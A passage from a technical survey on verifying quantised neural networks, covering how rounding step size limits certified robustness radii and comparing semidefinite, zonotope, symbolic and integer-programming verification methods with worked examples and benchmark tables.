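Other researchers avoid interior-point methods. First-order algorithms take many steps that each require little computation, and they do not store the large systems of equations that cause the n⁴ memory growth. Li and colleagues described a 2020 algorithm of this type as an exciting direction for their own bounds. The later comparison by Lan and colleagues is less encouraging, because it lists no certified images for that algorithm on networks with 100 or more neurons per layer.

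*(DNN)^2* (2026) factorises P into the product of a tall, thin matrix and its transpose. If the thin matrix has r columns, the solver has nr unknowns instead of about n²/2. "DNN" also stands for "doubly non-negative", which describes a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and no negative entries. Requiring P to have non-negative entries corresponds to including all the products of non-negative quantities discussed above, so this approach aims to keep the fuller constraint sets tractable. The paper calls it "a promising path toward scalable, tight neural network verification". The factorised problem is not convex, so a solver's answer may not be optimal, and a sound bound still needs valid multipliers.

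*SDP-CROWN* (2025) starts from bound propagation, which carries linear bounds through the network layer by layer and needs much less computation than a semidefinite programme. It is designed to make those bounds as tight as a semidefinite programme's. Both methods address verification in general. Applying them to a quantisation error bound would mean adding the second network, the cross terms and the rounding constraints, and it is unclear how much of their speed they would keep.

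## How the step size limits the certified radius

In tests by Li and colleagues, the error bound fell as the step size Δ fell. The certified radius is usually the quantity that matters for a classifier, and a calculation using only matrix norms shows how rounding reduces it. The result is looser than a semidefinite programme's, but it makes the role of Δ easy to see.

### How the error grows from layer to layer

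Suppose two networks have the same quantised weights. The reference network computes in exact real arithmetic and the other rounds its activations to the nearest quantised value, so the error comes only from rounding activations. Let Eₖ be a bound on the difference between any activation in layer k of one network and its counterpart in the other. The norm ‖W‖ of a weight matrix is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. If every input to the matrix changes by at most 1, no output changes by more than ‖W‖.

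1. The values entering layer k differ by at most Eₖ₋₁, so the weighted sums differ by at most ‖Wₖ‖Eₖ₋₁. The biases cancel.
2. The ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers.
3. Rounding to nearest adds an error of at most Δ/2.

Together these give

Eₖ ≤ ‖Wₖ‖ Eₖ₋₁ + Δ/2.

Suppose a network has three weight matrices of norm 2 and rounds its input and both hidden layers, but not its class scores.

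| Stage | Calculation | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded input | Δ/2 | 0.5Δ |
| First hidden layer | 2 × 0.5Δ + 0.5Δ | 1.5Δ |
| Second hidden layer | 2 × 1.5Δ + 0.5Δ | 3.5Δ |
| Class scores | 2 × 3.5Δ | 7Δ |

The input's rounding error passes through all three matrices and contributes 4Δ to the bound. Rounding in the first hidden layer contributes 2Δ, and in the second, Δ. If the inputs already lie on the grid, as 8-bit pixels often do, they have no rounding error and the bound falls to 3Δ.

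Truncation allows errors of up to Δ, which doubles the bound to 14Δ. Because truncation always rounds a ReLU's output down, the verifier can subtract Δ/2 from each hidden activation of the reference network, which reduces the error in those layers to at most Δ/2. It must then measure the margin on the shifted reference network. Clamping leaves the recursion unchanged if both networks clamp at the same values, because it never increases the distance between two values.

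### From error to radius

Let m be the reference network's margin at the chosen input, L the most that this margin can change per unit of perturbation, and E the error bound per class score. A perturbation of size r lowers the reference margin by at most Lr, and rounding takes away at most another 2E. The class is therefore safe while

m − Lr − 2E > 0.

In the example, each score changes by at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the largest change to any input coordinate. Two scores can move in opposite directions, so L = 16. With m = 2 and E = 7Δ, the certified radius is (2 − 14Δ)/16.

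| Step size Δ | Margin lost to rounding, 2E | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1/16 | 0.875 | 0.070 |
| 1/8 | 1.75 | 0.016 |
| 1/4 | 3.5 | None |

The certified radius reaches zero at Δ = 1/7. Using one more bit to reduce the step from 1/16 to 1/32 would add only 0.027 to the radius, because halving the step halves the radius lost to rounding. Inputs with smaller margins need smaller steps, so those near a class boundary lose their certificates first as the step grows. An input with a margin of 0.5, for example, would need a step below 1/28.

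Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, use the same argument without rounding but measure perturbations by Euclidean length. The difference between two scores then changes by at most √2 times the length of the change in the score vector, so √2 replaces 2. Rounding error is larger in this norm, because a layer of n activations can add an error of length √n · Δ/2, which is 5Δ for 100 neurons.

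### No Lipschitz constant, but a bound with an extra term

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Hashemi and colleagues use a semidefinite programme to bound this constant over a limited region. They first find the interval of values that can enter each neuron, and then the smallest and largest slope of its activation function on that interval. The resulting bound can be much smaller than a product of norms, which gives a larger certified radius. The bound holds only inside the region, so the radius cannot extend beyond it.

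The method needs a finite maximum slope, but rounding has none because its output jumps at every threshold. If such a jump changes a class score, the quantised network has no finite Lipschitz constant on any region that contains the threshold.

It does satisfy a weaker bound. Rounding to nearest pushes two values apart by at most Δ, and applying this limit at every rounded layer of the example shows that each class score satisfies

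|score(x) − score(x′)| ≤ 8‖x − x′‖ + 14Δ,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the largest difference in any coordinate. The term 14Δ remains however close the two inputs are.

The margin m should come from the reference network. Starting from the quantised network's own margin means comparing two rounded outputs, each with its own rounding error. The margin can then change by up to 16r + 28Δ, which doubles the rounding term in the bound.

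### Two proofs or one

The radius formula comes from a two-stage proof that certifies a margin for the reference network and then subtracts an allowance for rounding. Alternatively, the verifier can bound the quantised network's margin directly.

In *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) argue that a robustness guarantee requires certifying the quantised network itself. They are right that a proof that ignores rounding is not enough, but a two-stage proof with a valid error bound E also covers the quantised network. The two-stage proof does discard information that a direct proof can use.

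Using the term 2E assumes that both scores have their worst-case errors at the same time. Suppose the second hidden layer has two neurons, which the predicted class weights by (1, 1) and its rival by (1, −1). Each row has an absolute sum of 2, as before. An error in the first neuron moves both scores equally and cancels in the margin, which depends only on the second neuron, with weight 2. The margin's error is then at most 2 × 3.5Δ = 7Δ instead of 14Δ, and its sensitivity is 8 instead of 16. At Δ = 1/4 the certified radius is (2 − 1.75)/8 ≈ 0.031, whereas the score-by-score calculation certified no positive radius.

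The two-stage proof also doesn't account for the protection that rounding can give. If every coordinate of the chosen input is a grid value, any perturbation smaller than Δ/2 rounds back to the same input, and the quantised network returns the same scores. Running the network once therefore certifies a radius of 0.125 at Δ = 1/4 and 0.0625 at Δ = 1/8, both larger than the formula's results. At Δ = 1/16 this check certifies only 0.031, which is smaller than the formula's result. The check doesn't help when the input is close to a rounding threshold or the perturbations are whole grid steps.

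A direct semidefinite programme is also smaller, because it contains one network instead of two. In the four-layer example from the previous section, a single network with separate variables for its unrounded activations needs a vector of 83 entries, while the pair needs 123. The two-stage method lets a designer who already has m and L test each new step size with a line of arithmetic, whereas a direct proof must be redone whenever the number format changes.

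### What a finer step cannot repair

As Δ goes to zero, the certified radius approaches the largest radius that the method can prove for the unrounded network, which may be far below the true radius. For example, a classifier might have one input x, hidden activations y₁ = max(0, x) and y₂ = max(0, −x), and margin 1.1 − y₁ − y₂. Without rounding, the margin equals 1.1 − |x|, so the true radius around x = 0 is 1.1.

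The norm calculation allows both neurons to grow by |x| at once, although x can only activate one of them. It gives a sensitivity of 2 and a radius of 0.55. The ReLU equations y₁(y₁ − x) = 0 and y₂(y₂ + x) = 0 do better, because

x² − (y₁ + y₂)² = (x − y₁ + y₂)² + 2y₁(x − y₁) − 2y₂(x + y₂)

and the last two terms are zero. Hence y₁ + y₂ ≤ |x|, which gives the exact radius. If the network also rounds both hidden activations to nearest, each error band takes another Δ/2 from the margin. The certified radius is then (1.1 − Δ)/2 from norms and 1.1 − Δ from the quadratic constraints.

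| Step size Δ | Certified from norms | Certified from ReLU equations and error bands | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 1.500 |
| 1/2 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 1.250 |
| 1/4 | 0.425 | 0.850 | 1.125 |
| 1/8 | 0.488 | 0.975 | 1.063 |
| 1/16 | 0.519 | 1.038 | 1.094 |
| No rounding | 0.550 | 1.100 | 1.100 |

The norm calculation never certifies more than half the true radius, however fine the step. Semidefinite programmes have the same limitation on networks where their ReLU constraints are not exact. Lan and colleagues tested networks with no rounding, yet many images that might have been robust received no certificate.

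The true radius, in the last column of the table, does not follow the certified radii. It falls from 1.5 to 1.063 as the step shrinks, then rises again. The quantised classifier keeps its class until the active neuron rounds to a grid value above 1.1, and the radius at which that happens depends on how the grid lines up with 1.1. A smaller certified radius at a coarser step therefore means that the proof is weaker, while the network itself may be more robust.

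### Does true robustness rise with the number of bits?

In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020), Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner studied how quantisation affects robustness, using an exact solver that reproduces the integer arithmetic bit by bit. They constructed a network with one input and four hidden neurons that is robust around the input 1.5 with one or three fractional bits but not with two. Around 4.5, only the two-bit version is robust. With three fractional bits the network computes the same values as in real arithmetic, so the two-bit version's robustness differs from that of the real-valued network at both inputs.

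Adding bits can move a rounded value from one side of the original to the other. Rounding to nearest sends 5/16 to 1/2 with one fractional bit, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three. The rounding error can therefore push a score in different directions at different bit widths.

They then trained a handwritten-digit classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and quantised it to between 6 and 10 bits. The perturbation limit was one grey level for 200 images and two for another 100. The table covers the 244 images for which every check finished, and all its figures are percentages of those images. The last two columns give the share of images whose robustness changed with quantisation.

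| Bits | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust only before quantisation | Robust only after quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4 | 69.7 | 25.0 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 91.8 | 86.5 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 94.3 | 91.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 95.5 | 91.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Real-valued | 94.7 | 91.4 | – | – |

Robust accuracy over the whole set never fell as bits were added, but some individual images were robust at 7 bits and open to attack at 9 and 10. Even at 10 bits, verifying the real-valued network gave the wrong answer for the quantised network on a few images, with about one wrongly found robust and about one wrongly found vulnerable.

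At 6 bits, coarse rounding seems to reduce robust accuracy mainly by making the network misclassify more unperturbed images. The gap between accuracy and robust accuracy is 3.7 points at 6 bits, compared with 4.1 at 10 bits.

In another of their experiments, a network predicted students' mathematics scores, and the solver proved a limit on how far apart its predictions could be for two students who differed only in gender. That limit rose from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 at 6, while the average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6, so testing on typical data would not have revealed the change.

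*On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) later found the opposite trend in a digit classifier with 100 hidden neurons, whose weights it varied from 1 to 10 bits. Fewer bits tended to improve resistance to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves every pixel one step in the direction that most increases the network's loss, and one-bit weights did best. But surviving an attack doesn't prove that a network resists other perturbations, and gradients are a poor guide to a function made of flat steps. Giacobbe and colleagues found that an iterated version of the same attack missed about a tenth of the vulnerable images at 7 bits and none at 10. Some of the apparent robustness of low-bit networks may therefore reflect a weakness of the attack.

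### The same recursion in feedback control

In a control loop, each time step does the work of a layer. Suppose that a system's state x grows by 20 per cent per step if left alone and that a controller subtracts the rounded state:

x⁺ = 1.2x − q(x) = 0.2x − e.

With rounding to nearest, the next state x⁺ satisfies |x⁺| ≤ 0.2|x| + Δ/2, which is the layer recursion with a norm of 0.2. Because 0.2 is less than 1, earlier errors shrink at each step and the total error stays bounded however long the system runs. The state approaches the interval from −0.625Δ to 0.625Δ, since 0.5/(1 − 0.2) = 0.625.

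The state cannot settle at zero, because when |x| is below Δ/2 the controller receives a zero input and does nothing, so the state grows again. Ferrante and colleagues note that, because of this dead zone, no feedback gain can make the origin asymptotically stable when the system is not stable on its own. The proof therefore has to show that the state converges to a set around the origin.

For a linear system with a quantised input, Alsamadi and colleagues use an ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 to describe the set that every trajectory enters in finite time. Their main matrix inequality still holds when P and the multipliers S₁ and S₂ are all multiplied by the same factor. The step sizes appear only in a separate condition, ΔᵀS₁Δ ≤ τ, where τ is a number between 0 and 1. Halving every step size therefore lets all three matrices be four times larger, which halves the ellipsoid's width in every direction.

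A stable linear loop has a guaranteed set for every step size Δ, but a coarse step may make the set too large to be useful. If the application requires |x| to come within 0.05 of zero, the example above needs Δ ≤ 0.08. A classifier, by contrast, loses its certificate once rounding uses up the margin.

### Finding the coarsest acceptable step

Designers usually know the radius they need and want the fewest bits that preserve it, so they can solve the formula for Δ. With m = 2, L = 16 and a required radius of 0.05, rounding can reduce the margin by at most 2 − 16 × 0.05 = 1.2. Since 14Δ must stay below 1.2, the largest suitable power of two is Δ = 1/16.

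The layers can also have different steps. If the input and the two hidden layers use Δ₀, Δ₁ and Δ₂, the condition becomes

4Δ₀ + 2Δ₁ + Δ₂ < 0.6.

With a step size of 1/16 everywhere, the left side of the inequality is 0.4375. Coarsening the second hidden layer to 1/8 raises it to 0.5, which is acceptable. Coarsening the input to 1/8 instead raises it to 0.6875, which is too large.

The order of the search also affects how many bits are needed. A greedy search that starts at the input and always takes the coarsest step that still fits would choose 1/8, 1/32 and 1/32, which need 13 fractional bits in total. It uses most of the error allowance on the first layer and leaves little for the others. Steps of 1/16, 1/16 and 1/8 need only 11 bits.

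*Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks* (2024) automates bit-width selection with a tool called Quadapter, which quantises weights and biases but leaves activations unrounded. It works in two passes:

1. Starting from the outputs, it computes for each layer a set of values from which the rest of the unquantised network is certain to give an acceptable output. Each set comes from an optimisation problem with both continuous and yes-or-no variables.
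2. Starting from the input, it tries each layer with 1 to 16 fractional bits. It keeps the smallest number for which all values that the quantised layer can produce lie inside that layer's set.

If no width works, the tool returns "unknown". The experiments used networks with two to six hidden layers of 100 to 512 neurons, trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. Each network had 250 tasks, which paired 50 images with five radii. Quadapter solved almost all of the tasks on two of the four architectures and most on a third. On the remaining architecture, the failures came from sets that were too small to contain the quantised values. Adding layers shrank these sets more than widening layers did.

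In each layer before the output, a relaxed version lets a quarter of the neurons leave their sets. It stays sound because it still checks the output in full. It solved more tasks on average, usually with fewer bits in the early layers and more in the last one. This allocation probably follows the same greedy pattern as the example above.

Each of those tasks produced bit widths for one image at one radius, but a product needs a single format for all inputs. Combining the results by taking the largest width found for each layer is not sound, because an image that is robust at 7 bits may not be robust at 9, so the combined format needs its own proof for every image.

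*CEG4N* (2022) alternates between two steps instead. An optimiser proposes the smallest bit widths that meet the conditions collected so far, and a verifier checks whether the quantised network is equivalent to the original. If the check fails, the counterexample becomes an additional condition in the next optimisation. The process ends when a proposal passes or when the largest permitted width fails. This method doesn't assume that more bits are safer, but it requires a full verification in every round.

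For larger networks, *ARQ* (2024) guides the choice of bit widths with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. The resulting certificates hold with high confidence rather than certainty, and they apply to the vote, not to a single run of the network.

### Training for a coarse step

Training for smaller norms can reduce the effect of a given step size on the certified radius. If it reduced each norm in the running example from 2 to 1.5 without reducing the margin, L would fall from 16 to 6.75 and E from 7Δ to about 3.56Δ. The radius at Δ = 1/4 would rise from zero to 0.032. In practice, such training usually reduces accuracy or the margin to some extent.

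Lechner and colleagues build rounding into interval bound propagation, which passes the whole input region through the network as intervals, and train on the worst output within them. *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks* (Dang, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) considers every quantised network whose inputs, parameters and activations are within a maximum rounding distance of the original's. Because both the weights and the activations are then unknown, their products make the bounding problem bilinear. A faster interval-based version can run during training.

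Unlike a certified radius, their guarantee covers only a finite list of inputs, not the regions around them. It also avoids the irregular behaviour of individual formats. A larger rounding distance allows every network that a smaller one does, so the worst case cannot improve as the distance grows. A certificate for a given distance therefore covers every finer format whose rounding stays within that distance.

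Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, train for weight rounding by treating it as an attack. At each training iteration, their method searches for the change of up to η per weight that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. They prove that this worst-case loss is at least the loss of the quantised network if the quantisation step is no larger than η. Rounding to nearest moves a weight by at most half a step, so their argument would also work for a step of up to 2η. The proof needs the exact worst case, which gradient methods only approximate, so training alone does not certify robustness. They check robustness afterwards with a separate verifier.

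The table shows the percentage of test images that the trained networks classify correctly with a robustness certificate, before and after conversion to 8-bit integers. SABR is a certified training method that does not account for quantisation, and QA-IBP is Lechner and colleagues' method, as reproduced by Xu and Singh.

| Data and perturbation limit | SABR | QA-IBP | Xu and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
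| Digits, 0.1 | 98.22 → 56.14 | 98.34 → 95.21 | 98.16 → 95.62 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 93.40 → 15.23 | 92.13 → 91.24 | 92.89 → 92.01 |
| Colour photographs, 2/255 | 62.83 → 17.86 | 58.26 → 56.90 | 60.73 → 58.33 |
| Colour photographs, 8/255 | 35.13 → 1.12 | 22.53 → 20.75 | 32.65 → 28.81 |

Both quantisation-aware methods keep most of their certificates, while SABR loses most of its own. Some of SABR's loss may come from the way the experiment quantised or certified the network. On the hardest task, SABR's certified accuracy also drops from 35.13 to 12.11 per cent in 16-bit floating point, where relative rounding error is normally below 0.05 per cent. Rounding errors that small should rarely change a well-scaled network so much.

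A larger η reduces the loss of certified accuracy from quantisation, but it also lowers the accuracy certified before quantisation. On the hardest task, η = 0.1 gives 36.27 per cent certified accuracy before quantisation and 16.72 per cent after conversion to 8-bit integers. Raising η to 0.25 changes these figures to 32.65 and 28.81 per cent. At η = 1, quantisation has little effect, but certified accuracy is below 16 per cent both before and after it.

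## Choosing between quadratic constraints and other verification methods

At least five families of methods can prove an error bound or a robustness claim for a quantised network. They differ in how precisely they model the rounding function, which affects both how tight the result is and how large a network they can handle.

Interval methods keep only the bounds on the quantisation error, so each neuron's value becomes a range. Zonotopes write each value as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, which are unknowns between −1 and 1. Neurons that share a symbol vary together, so part of their uncertainty can cancel. Symbolic methods keep linear upper and lower bounds on each neuron. Semidefinite programmes keep products of pairs of variables. Integer-programming and bit-vector solvers are exact because they encode the quantisation steps themselves.

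### One neuron through every method

For example, suppose a neuron receives an input x between −2 and 2, measured in quantisation steps so that Δ = 1. The original neuron returns z = max(0, x). The quantised neuron rounds x to the nearest integer and clamps the result between 0 and 15, so its output y is 0, 1 or 2.

The error y − z involves both networks, and its true range is −0.5 to 0.5. The expression y − x/2 involves only the quantised network and represents a later neuron that also receives x by a second route. Its true range is −0.25 to 1.25, with the lowest values just below x = 0.5, where y is still 0, and the highest at x = 1.5, where y jumps to 2.

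With interval bounds, y and z both lie between 0 and 2, so subtracting the ranges gives an error between −2 and 2. The intervals also allow y = 2 when x = −2, so the upper bound on y − x/2 is 3.

A zonotope represents x as 2ε₁ and encloses the staircase in a sloping strip, y = (4/7)x + 3/7 + (5/7)ε₂. Most of the x term cancels in y − x/2, which leaves a range of −0.43 to 1.29. A constrained zonotope adds linear inequalities, here y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 2, and a linear programme then finds the exact range.

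**Symbolic bounds.** QEBVerif's symbolic mode first handles the rounding, which widens the range to ±2.5, and then the ReLU. This gives the bounds y ≥ 0 and y ≤ x/2 + 1.5, so y − x/2 lies between −1 and 1.5.

**Semidefinite programme.** The linear bounds give the exact lower limit, because y − x/2 + ¼ = ½y + ½(y − x + ½). For the upper limit, the input range, the rounded-ReLU constraint and the output limit y(2 − y) ≥ 0 give

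97/72 − (y − x/2) = (1/18)(4 − x²) + ⅓y(x + ½ − y) + ⅙y(2 − y) + ½(y − x/3 − 3/2)².

The bound is therefore 97/72, or about 1.35. The points (x, y) ≈ (2.694, 2.398) and (−0.861, 1.213) satisfy the constraints on average, up to rounding, and reach the same value, so no other multipliers give a tighter bound.

One kind of exact solver uses an integer programme, which introduces a whole number k with k − ½ ≤ x ≤ k + ½ and sets y = max(0, k). Another kind, the bit-vector solver, represents x as an integer on a finer grid and models the hardware's shift and clamp bit by bit.

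| Method | Error y − z | Combination y − x/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −2 to 2 | −1 to 3 |
| Zonotopes, one per network | −3.43 to 3.29 | −0.43 to 1.29 |
| Constrained zonotopes, one per network | −2 to 2 | −0.25 to 1.25 |
| QEBVerif, symbolic mode | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1 to 1.5 |
| Semidefinite programme | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.25 to 1.35 |
| Integer programme | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.25 to 1.25 |

The two columns rank the methods differently because a tight bound on y − x/2 requires following the staircase closely, while a tight error bound requires linking the two networks. Constrained zonotopes follow the staircase exactly. But if each network has its own zonotope, the calculation doesn't require both neurons to receive the same x. Using the same ε₁ in both would narrow the plain zonotope's error range to between −1.43 and 1.29. The semidefinite programme gets its ±0.5 from the cross terms and the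 extra variable for the unrounded activation.

A designer can also use constraints from one method in another. The upper edge of the zonotope's strip gives the constraint y ≤ 4(x + 2)/7. Adding this constraint and y ≤ 2 to the semidefinite programme, with multipliers 7/8 and 1/8 respectively, lowers the upper limit from 1.35 to the exact value of 1.25.

### Tracking the difference between the networks

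QEBVerif was designed for error bounds, and its first stage works on the difference between the networks throughout. Suppose a neuron has weight w and input x in the original network, and w̃ and x̃ in the quantised one. Then

w̃x̃ − wx = w̃(x̃ − x) + (w̃ − w)x.

The first term carries forward the difference from the previous layer, and the second adds the effect of rounding the weight. Rounding the sum adds at most half a step. Zhang and colleagues apply this layer by layer. They distinguish 18 cases at each activation, because the original network's ReLU has three possible states over the region (always on, always off or undecided) and the clamped version has six.

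On their toy network, with each input allowed to vary by up to three grid steps, this bounds the error between −0.245 and 0.118. Subtracting the two networks' output ranges, computed with intervals, would give −0.354 to 0.330. Evaluating both networks at all 49 grid points gives the true range, −0.152 to 0.002.

The symbolic mode writes the values in both networks as linear expressions in the inputs and subtracts them before substituting numbers, so common terms cancel. The table shows its results on 8-bit digit classifiers, with the number of tasks proved and the average time in each cell. Each network had 150 tasks, which paired 30 images with five error bounds between 1 and 8. Each pixel could change by up to three grey levels.

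| Hidden layers | Subtracting output ranges | Tracking with intervals | Tracking symbolically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 64, 0.8 s | 135, 0.8 s | 136, 1.4 s |
| 2 of 100 | 0, 1.5 s | 66, 1.5 s | 108, 2.8 s |
| 3 of 100 | 0, 2.4 s | 0, 2.4 s | 86, 4.6 s |
| 2 of 512 | 1, 11.3 s | 50, 11.2 s | 128, 21.5 s |
| 4 of 1,024 | 0, 125 s | 0, 126 s | 27, 274 s |

Some of the 150 claims may be false, so the highest possible score is unknown.

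At very low bit widths the ranking can reverse, with subtracting ranges proving more tasks than the symbolic mode. Zhang and colleagues also tested a network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks are a standard verification benchmark. With 4 bits and the smallest region, subtracting ranges proved 15 of 25 tasks and the symbolic mode proved none. Their error intervals had average widths of 0.70 and 145.7, respectively. With 10 bits, the symbolic mode proved all 25 and subtracting ranges proved none. Zhang and colleagues explain that the symbolic mode adds half a step of uncertainty at each neuron, which later layers magnify. Subtracting ranges probably benefits from coarse steps because both ends of a range often round to the same value.

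### One strip for rounding and clamping

Debbas and colleagues built the first zonotope method for quantisation error, to their knowledge. Zonotopes pass through weights and biases without any loss, so the difficulty lies in the activation. Handling the rounding and the clamp separately would add two noise symbols per neuron and ignore how the two operations fit together. Their method encloses both in a single strip, which needs only one new symbol:

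λx + μ − h ≤ y ≤ λx + μ + h.

The slope λ depends on where the neuron's input interval [l, u] lies relative to the thresholds −½ and C + ½, where C is the largest possible output. R is the difference between the largest and smallest outputs over the interval. All values are in steps.

| Input interval | Slope λ |
|---|---|
| Entirely below the lower threshold | 0, since y = 0 |
| Entirely above the upper threshold | 0, since y = C |
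| Between the thresholds | 1, or 0 if y is constant |
| Across the lower threshold only | R / (R − l − ½) |
| Across the upper threshold only | R / (u − q(l) − ½) |
| Across both | The smaller of C / (u − ½) and C / (C − l − ½) |

In every case the formulas simplify to the same half-height, h = ½[R − λ(R − 1)]. For the neuron above, R = 2 and l = −2, so λ = 2/3.5 = 4/7 and h = 5/7.

The paper's optimality theorem has two parts. The first is that no strip with a non-negative slope is thinner than the chosen one for the same input interval. Between the thresholds, this holds because the output jumps by 1 at a single input, so any strip that contains both ends of the jump has a half-height of at least ½.

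With up to four extra inequalities per neuron, a constrained zonotope restricts the allowed region to the convex hull of the staircase, the smallest convex set that contains it. This gives exact bounds on any linear function of one neuron's input and output.

Neither part covers a whole network. Combining the best convex set for each neuron does not give the best convex set for a layer, because neurons in the same layer depend on the same inputs. The interval from l to u also comes from earlier approximations. The experiments mostly used a lighter version with two extra inequalities per neuron, which the second part does not cover either. The lighter version gave bounds less than 0.6 per cent wider than the full version and ran 35 to 46 per cent faster.

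### The collision-avoidance test

Debbas and colleagues compared their methods with QEBVerif's symbolic mode on ten ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They tested each network at 6, 8 and 10 bits with five radii, for a total of 150 experiments. The table gives the average width of the error interval for each radius. Radii are measured in steps of the 8-bit input grid.

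| Radius | Zonotopes | Constrained zonotopes | QEBVerif, symbolic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |
| All | 361.1 | 230.0 | 145.3 |

The average time for plain zonotopes never exceeded 3 ms. Between the smallest and largest radius, the average time rose from 94 to 691 ms for constrained zonotopes and from 422 to 660 ms for the symbolic mode.

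QEBVerif does better on the overall averages, but the largest radius alone contributes about 60 per cent of each average. At radii 3 and 6, constrained zonotopes give intervals 84 and 68 per cent narrower than QEBVerif's and take less time. Some of the speed difference may come from the programming languages, since the zonotope code is in Julia and QEBVerif is in Python.

The advantage at small radii also depends on the number of bits. At radius 6 with 6 bits, constrained zonotopes had an average width of 5.1, against 34.3 for QEBVerif's symbolic mode. With 10 bits, the symbolic mode was slightly better, with an average width of 2.8 against 3.7 for constrained zonotopes. The low-bit result would be more convincing if the comparison had included QEBVerif's interval mode. When Zhang and colleagues tested one of these networks with 6 bits and radius 3, the average width was 1.41 in interval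 mode and 2.58 in symbolic mode. Debbas and colleagues centred all 150 of their experiments on the same input point, so the crossover could be different elsewhere in the input space.

Even the smallest average widths are large for practical use. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove error bounds of 0.05 to 0.4 on this benchmark, and the loosest of these, 0.4, requires an interval no wider than 0.8.

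### When more bits do not tighten the bound

At radius 19, both zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3 per cent between 6 and 10 bits, although the quantisation step became 16 times smaller. This is probably because the method analyses the two networks separately. When two zonotopes share no noise symbols, the width of their difference is the sum of their widths. Even if quantisation changed nothing, the reported error interval would be about twice as wide as the original network's output range.

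The original network's range does not depend on the number of bits, and the quantised network's range hardly does, because its hidden values are capped at 3.94, 3.98 and 4.00 for 6, 8 and 10 bits. At radius 19, the method's bound therefore mostly reflects how far the outputs can move over the region and how loosely the strips enclose the activations, with almost no contribution from rounding.

Rounding noticeably affects a bound only when its contribution is comparable to the looseness from everything else, so a bound may not improve as bits are added, even if the true quantisation error falls. QEBVerif's symbolic bound improved with the number of bits at radius 19 because it tracks the difference between the original and quantised networks. A designer can check whether rounding matters by recalculating the bound with two more bits. If the bound does not change, a finer format will not tighten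 it, and splitting the input region or using a method that links the two networks makes more sense.

Sharing symbols for the input alone is not enough, because the activations in each network add their own symbols at every layer, and these cannot cancel. When Debbas and colleagues tried it, the average width was 361.18 instead of 361.11. Their paper mentions differential zonotopes, which Teuber and colleagues (2025) used to track relationships between two networks. Combining those with the round-and-clamp strip seems a natural next step.

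### Exact solvers

If tracking fails to prove an error bound, QEBVerif moves on to integer programming. It encodes both networks exactly, using integer variables for the rounding and binary variables for the ReLUs and clamps. Gurobi, a commercial solver, then searches for an input at which the error reaches the proposed bound. If it finds one, the bound is false, and if it proves that none exists, the bound holds. The differences tracked in the first stage can serve as extra constraints.

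Zhang and colleagues ran 2,700 tasks, each limited to one hour, on networks with 100 to 1,024 hidden neurons and 4 to 10 bits.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Symbolic tracking | 60.19% |
| Symbolic tracking, then integer programming | 85.67% |
| The same, with tracked differences as constraints | 88.59% |

The last step solved 79 more tasks, and about 300 remained unsolved. Part of the gain from integer programming comes from refuting false claims, which tracking cannot do. Only the tests of tracking included the largest network, which has 4,096 hidden neurons.

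Zhang and colleagues also used the exact stage to compare error with robustness for a classifier with 100 hidden neurons, using 30 images. As the perturbation grew from 3 to 7 grey levels, the 8-bit version stayed robust and its error hardly changed, while the 4-bit version became less robust and its error grew. They suggest using error bounds to help choose a format. This is weak evidence because they compared only two formats, and a guarantee still requires the original network's margin.

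For robustness and output ranges, only the quantised network needs an encoding. Bit-vector solvers do this by turning each bit of each number into a logical variable. Henzinger and colleagues made the approach faster in three ways:

- An initial range analysis finds variables whose values are already certain, which the encoding can replace with constants.
- Each remaining variable gets only as many bits as its range requires.
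- The encoding removes calculations that repeat at the level of individual bits.

Bit-vector verification is reportedly up to three orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools on two robustness benchmarks, but the networks it can handle are still small, such as the digit classifier with 96 hidden neurons that Giacobbe and colleagues checked.

Zhang and colleagues report that two integer programming methods, QVIP and an encoding by Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022), outperform the bit-vector method of Henzinger and colleagues. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, by Huang and colleagues (2024), is listed by Debbas and colleagues as a more recent exact method based on integer programming. Debbas and colleagues consider all the exact methods computationally demanding and hard to scale. They suggest hybrid zonotopes as a possible successor. These add binary variables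 to a zonotope and can represent a ReLU exactly.

### What the hardness result means for these solvers

The PSPACE-hardness proof by Henzinger and colleagues starts from quantified Boolean formulas, which alternate between "for all" and "there exists". A variable after "there exists" may depend on all the "for all" variables before it. With k of those variables, describing the dependence can take a truth table with 2ᵏ entries. The proof stores each table in a single 2ᵏ-bit number and uses small networks to check that the tables are consistent.

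With 20 "for all" variables, each number needs more than a million bits. The input to the verification problem stays short because the width is written as a single binary number, and 1,048,576 takes only 21 binary digits.

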